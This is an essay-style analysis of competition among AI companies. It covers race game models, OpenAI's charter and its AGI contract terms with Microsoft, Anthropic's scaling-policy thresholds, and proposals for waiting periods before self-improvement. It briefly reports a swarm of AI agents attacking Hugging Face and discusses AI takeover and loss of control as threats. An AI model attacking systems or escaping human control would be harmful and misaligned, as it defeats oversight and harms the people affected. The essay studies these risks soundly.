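A company that rushes when AGI is probably years away gives up many years of better earnings for a small chance of winning immediately, but it has little left to give up once AGI is probably months away. The prospect of losing those earnings discourages rushing only if each company can tell when the other starts. Companies that want an agreement should therefore make it, and find a way to check it, before they all believe AGI is near.

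A single stopping point would also miss many of the dangers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list several independent ones, including AI takeover, misuse, war and a gradual loss of human power, and argue that these could arise at different stages, some long after AGI. A company might keep its first AGI under control and then lose control of a later model, which is a reason to be able to stop more than once. Racing makes stopping repeatedly harder and leaves researchers less time to study each model before the next one replaces it.

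### Competing as usual because there is no finish line

Askell and colleagues, all then at OpenAI, point out that most discussion of AI races assumes the race has a definite end. They suggest that AI companies may instead be in a perpetual race to stay ahead of one another. Coming second in such a race often has advantages, since a follower can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes. If those advantages are large enough, companies have little reason to rush.

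They also list five conditions that help competitors cooperate on safety. One is trust. The other four correspond to numbers in the two-firm game, here with a risk of 10 per cent:

| Condition | One firm wins everything | The firms share a market |
|---|---|---|
| Both gain a lot if both are careful | 50 each | 50 each |
| A firm gains little by rushing alone | Gains 22 | Loses 1.4 |
| A careful firm loses little if its rival rushes | Loses 32 | Loses 8.6 |
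| Both lose a lot if both rush | Lose 9.5 each | Lose 9.5 each |

Removing the finish line changes only the two middle rows, but that is enough to make care the best choice.

If the race has no end, a firm that rushes also risks its future profits. In the third row of the original table, a firm that rushes against a careful rival gains about 3.5 but takes a 1 per cent risk of losing everything. If at least seven more rounds worth 50 each lie ahead, the expected loss exceeds the gain, so the firm does better to be careful even when the risk is only 1 per cent. This is the best argument for treating AI like other industries. A race without an end also gives customers and courts time to punish careless firms, and regulators time to learn what to look for.

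However, managers have to look seven rounds ahead, and many are under pressure over this year's results. If both firms keep rushing for 20 rounds, each adding a 1 per cent risk of disaster per round, the chance of at least one disaster is about 33 per cent. In the winner-takes-all race, where each firm adds a 10 per cent risk once, the chance is 19 per cent. Society might recover and learn from some of the disasters in a gradual race, but that race could still be more dangerous overall.

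The usual pressures for safety may also be weaker in AI. Askell and colleagues note that customers cannot easily judge how safe a complex model is, and that even its developers may not know. If progress is continuous but very fast, courts and regulators may act too late to influence companies, and each company may treat the contest as its only chance to win. Competing as usual is therefore reasonable only if progress is slow enough for these institutions to work.

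Other industries don't usually race to the bottom on safety, even when companies would gain a lot by getting to market sooner, as drug companies would. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, lawsuits and customers make it too expensive to sell dangerous products. Companies can cooperate on safety and still compete on everything else.

In the shared market with a 1 per cent risk, a penalty of 3.5 for rushing is enough to make both firms careful. In the winner-takes-all game with a 10 per cent risk, the penalty has to be more than 22.5. It also has to come before any disaster, because a firm could not pay after losing everything and would not have to after winning total dominance. A government can impose such a penalty on companies within its borders, though some might move abroad to avoid it. Imposing one on the United States or China is harder, which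 is why so much of the literature on states is about trust and verification.

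## What thresholds have AI companies written into their commitments?

OpenAI and Anthropic have both set written conditions for themselves that would change how they compete or what they owe to others. OpenAI wrote its conditions as if AGI were a single event, while Anthropic's conditions refer to particular abilities and to how fast its own models improve.

### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

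In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

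Merging two rivals makes sense if AGI is a single threshold that teams are racing to reach. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, fewer teams usually means safer AI, and a team with no competitors has no reason to cut corners on safety. OpenAI later cited its charter's clause on assisting a rival, along with its cap on investors' returns, as ways to align its incentives with a good outcome.

The clause works best when one project is clearly ahead. Suppose three companies are equally likely to build AGI first, and there is a 90 per cent chance that one of them will do so within two years. Each then has a 30 per cent chance of being first, so if "success" means winning, nobody meets the condition. If it means building AGI at all, each company might have an 80 per cent chance, so all three would meet the condition and OpenAI would have to choose which rival to help.

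OpenAI itself would decide whether a rival was safety-conscious, what counted as AGI and how close the rival was to it, because the charter names no outside judge. It would do so knowing that it could lose its business if it found the condition met. By late 2026 someone could argue that the condition already held. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance of AI able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, and Anthropic had the top score on Epoch AI's index. OpenAI could reply that Anthropic was not careful enough to qualify, or that Anthropic's lead was too small to matter.

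In April 2026, OpenAI left the promise out of a new set of principles (Euronews, 2026). That month its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. His solution was to share the technology widely so that nobody has the ring. This fits the multipolar picture, in which no single project decides the outcome. OpenAI then has less reason to stand aside for another project, which also suits a company that wants to keep competing.

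### AGI as a contract term

OpenAI's agreements with Microsoft attached commercial consequences to achieving AGI. When Microsoft invested in 2019, OpenAI planned to license some "pre-AGI" technologies to Microsoft, whose commercial rights would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, points out that such a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter. TechRadar describes the original clause as rather vague and says that only OpenAI could trigger it.

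According to documents The Information reported on in December 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on a financial test in 2023. OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, but it also depends on competition. If five companies sold AI that could do any office job, competition might push prices so low that none of them made much money. A company with a monopoly on a much weaker product could reach $100 billion first.

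In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. They also reduced the consequences of such a declaration, and in April 2026 they removed most of the remaining ones.

| | October 2025 agreement | April 2026 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
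| Exclusive rights | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The 2025 agreement also let Microsoft pursue AGI without OpenAI. According to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*, if Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to do this before AGI was declared, it had to stay within a limit on computing power. An auditor could check compliance from data-centre records without having to decide whether any system was generally intelligent.

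Under the contract, declaring its own system AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, while under the charter, admitting that a careful rival was close to AGI would have obliged it to stop competing. OpenAI therefore had reason to set a lower bar for its own systems than for a rival's. The expert panel was a check on OpenAI declaring AGI too early, but there was no similar check on how it judged rivals.

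Under the April 2026 terms, OpenAI's payments continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", which Willison takes to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Dates and caps are easier to enforce than a judgment about whether a system is AGI, but they would work less well in a safety commitment, because a dangerous system could arrive years before or after any date the company chose.

### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

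Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had several thresholds from the start. The first version, from September 2023, paired capability levels with the safeguards each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

In March 2025 Anthropic split its threshold for AI research into two levels, the ability to fully automate entry-level research work and the ability to speed up AI progress dramatically. An AI could reach either level without the other. One that did everything a junior researcher does might barely speed up a company that lacked chips for experiments, while one that still needed people for some of the work might make research several times faster.

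Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, released in February 2026, dropped the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous. Anthropic argued that following such a rule blindly while rivals continued would not make the world safer. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, treats the change as a matter of trust. Anthropic's argument could be right, since a careful company that withdraws may leave the race to careless ones. But Anthropic already had competitors when it made the promise, and a promise to pause gives little assurance if competition is reason enough to drop it.

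Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. By Cotra's account, it sets two conditions for "dramatically accelerated progress":

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research.
2. The cause is plausibly AI automating research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

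This threshold is separate from AGI. Anthropic could cross it with models that fail at many ordinary tasks, and it could build an AGI without crossing it if research had become hard enough.

Whether progress counts as doubled depends on the baseline. Suppose Anthropic's index had risen by 13.6 points a year on average, but by 16 points a year during its fastest sustained stretch. Progress of 27.2 points a year would be double the average but only 1.7 times the fastest rate, so it would fall short. The second condition is easier to meet, since AI only has to be a plausible cause.

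METR calculated from figures in the private version of Anthropic's August risk report that one of the company's main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. Brinsa writes that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR thought the models Anthropic had on 15 July might already have crossed the early-warning threshold, but agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe.

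In early November Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market launch that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. METR published its assessment on 5 November, and Cotra concluded the next day that Anthropic had probably already crossed it. On 10 November Anthropic amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones.

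Letting expectations count is sensible, because a warning based only on past measurements comes late. But a company with modest expectations could keep saying it had not reached the threshold. If Anthropic did cross the threshold in mid-July, it announced this almost four months later, which at twice the old pace was time for nearly eight months' worth of progress.

### What Anthropic did next

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining would now start in January and could be delayed further if security and safety work went badly. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than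 18,000 security issues. The company had also postponed full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones.

Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. He presented these measures as voluntary steps towards the legislation he wants, so it is unclear whether the threshold caused any of them.

Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Anthropic's CEO calling a six-week training delay "very substantial" when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic's researchers can keep improving algorithms while they wait to start the large training run.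 A delay can therefore reduce a company's lead while doing very little to postpone dangerous capabilities.

### Putting a minimum on the length of the loop

In July 2026 employees of all the major Western AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the number of signatories at about 1,337. People would need the ability to slow down under almost any account of takeoff, but the letter's focus on automated research shows that the signatories were worried about the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI development.

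Amodei endorsed pacing that September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. He compares studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are close enough to dangerous ones that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

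Like OpenAI's case for learning from each system in turn, this argument depends on progress being continuous and slow enough for researchers to apply what they learn. That is the reason for the proposal to slow progress down.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes recursive self-improvement as a spectrum, though people often treat it as something AI either does or doesn't do. At one end, AI writes code to filter training data, and at the other it builds its own successor without human involvement or understanding. To draw a line between them, Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before companies may use a significantly stronger model to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

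A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If AI lets a company build each new model in half the time the last one took, and no research happens during the wait, the wait takes up a growing share of the time between models.

| Time to build the model | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 134 days | 195 days |
| 60 days | 74 days | 135 days |
| 30 days | 44 days | 105 days |
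| 15 days | 29 days | 90 days |
| Total: 225 days | 281 days | 525 days |

The 14-day wait makes the first round 12 per cent longer but nearly doubles the length of the last. No round can be shorter than the wait, however fast the research becomes, which would rule out a mathematical singularity.

Real waits would achieve less than the table suggests, because researchers could keep working with the previous model. Lifland estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. Lifland also assumes that the wait applies to every small improvement, whereas Amodei's proposal covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company could avoid waiting by releasing a series of minor updates,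 none of them significant alone.

Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. Lifland estimates that keeping it throughout takeoff would postpone the same two milestones by about two and four weeks respectively, though he still sees some value in practising the method. But if only one company waits, three 14-day waits could erase a six-week lead over a rival. If every company has to wait, the leader keeps its lead, which is a good reason to make the rule law.

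### Stopping before the threshold

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the offer almost worthless. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Häggström had described Amodei's September plan as slowing to 50 km/h when the driver needed to stop, and now thinks 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes, optimistically, that a self-improving AI would need six more generations to reach a critical level, in which case six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

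The disagreement depends on how people expect humans to lose control. If that happens at a single threshold in an unknown place, slowing down only delays it, unless developers use the time to find the threshold. Slower development helps more if problems worsen gradually first, because developers then have a better chance of noticing them and turning back. Amodei relies on this second picture. He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

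According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Christiano proposes an immediate pause in algorithmic progress, lasting until AI companies' alignment methods and security are ready. Christiano sees about an even chance of disaster if the companies press ahead as fast as they can. He doubts that their risk assessments would reveal in time that things were going wrong, so he has good reason not to wait for a threshold. His proposal assumes that takeoff will be continuous but too fast for anyone to stop safely halfway.

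A pause in algorithmic progress would be hard to verify because a researcher can work out a better training method on a whiteboard. Lifland and his colleagues favour limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research, which would be easier to verify because inspectors can count chips. They want to pause that research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown. They think making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the US lead over China, so they doubt that a slowdown in the US alone would be enough.

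OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) allows for two kinds of takeoff. It proposes few new rules for AI at roughly the current level, which OpenAI thought society could handle like other technologies. It also considers superintelligence arriving too fast for ordinary regulation, and suggests that safety research could help decide whether the whole field should slow down as it approaches systems capable of recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has since said that it is ready to withhold further scaling. This approach requires someone to recognise when ordinary rules are no longer enough, but METR's findings suggest that AI can start speeding up its own development without any obvious break.

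### Who may slow the industry down?

An agreement among companies to slow down may be illegal. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to offer customers less, and a slowdown could do that, whatever its purpose. Amodei accepts that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. Anthropic's 14-day wait avoids the problem because it requires no agreement, and a law that applied to every company would also avoid it.

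Critics also suspect the motives of a leading company that asks for rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself at all. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain.

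Parts of the plan could favour Anthropic. Audits and resident inspectors cost a small company a larger share of its budget, and a slowdown tends to preserve companies' current positions. But Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and says that complying with AI legislation should not protect companies from lawsuits. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei opposes any weakening of existing liability. A company seeking protection from regulation would usually ask for limits on state laws and for weaker liability.

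Amodei hopes that good practices will spread even without laws. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. He accepts that this "race to the top" works better when Anthropic leads, and that leading also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's standards are still far too low, so encouraging others to match them does not make up for encouraging them to race.

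The more a company would lose by reaching its own threshold, the stronger its incentive to decide that it hasn't. Nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold, which counts in its favour. But METR had published its findings five days before the announcement, and the announcement did not oblige Anthropic to stop. A threshold that triggered an automatic six-month pause would be a much harder test of the company's honesty.

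Amodei's answer is to give outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic has begun to do. The evaluators could then check Anthropic's reasoning before it announced a conclusion. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk even when Anthropic removed the evidence for them. An evaluator on similar terms could announce that a company had crossed a threshold, though the public would still have to trust the evaluator.
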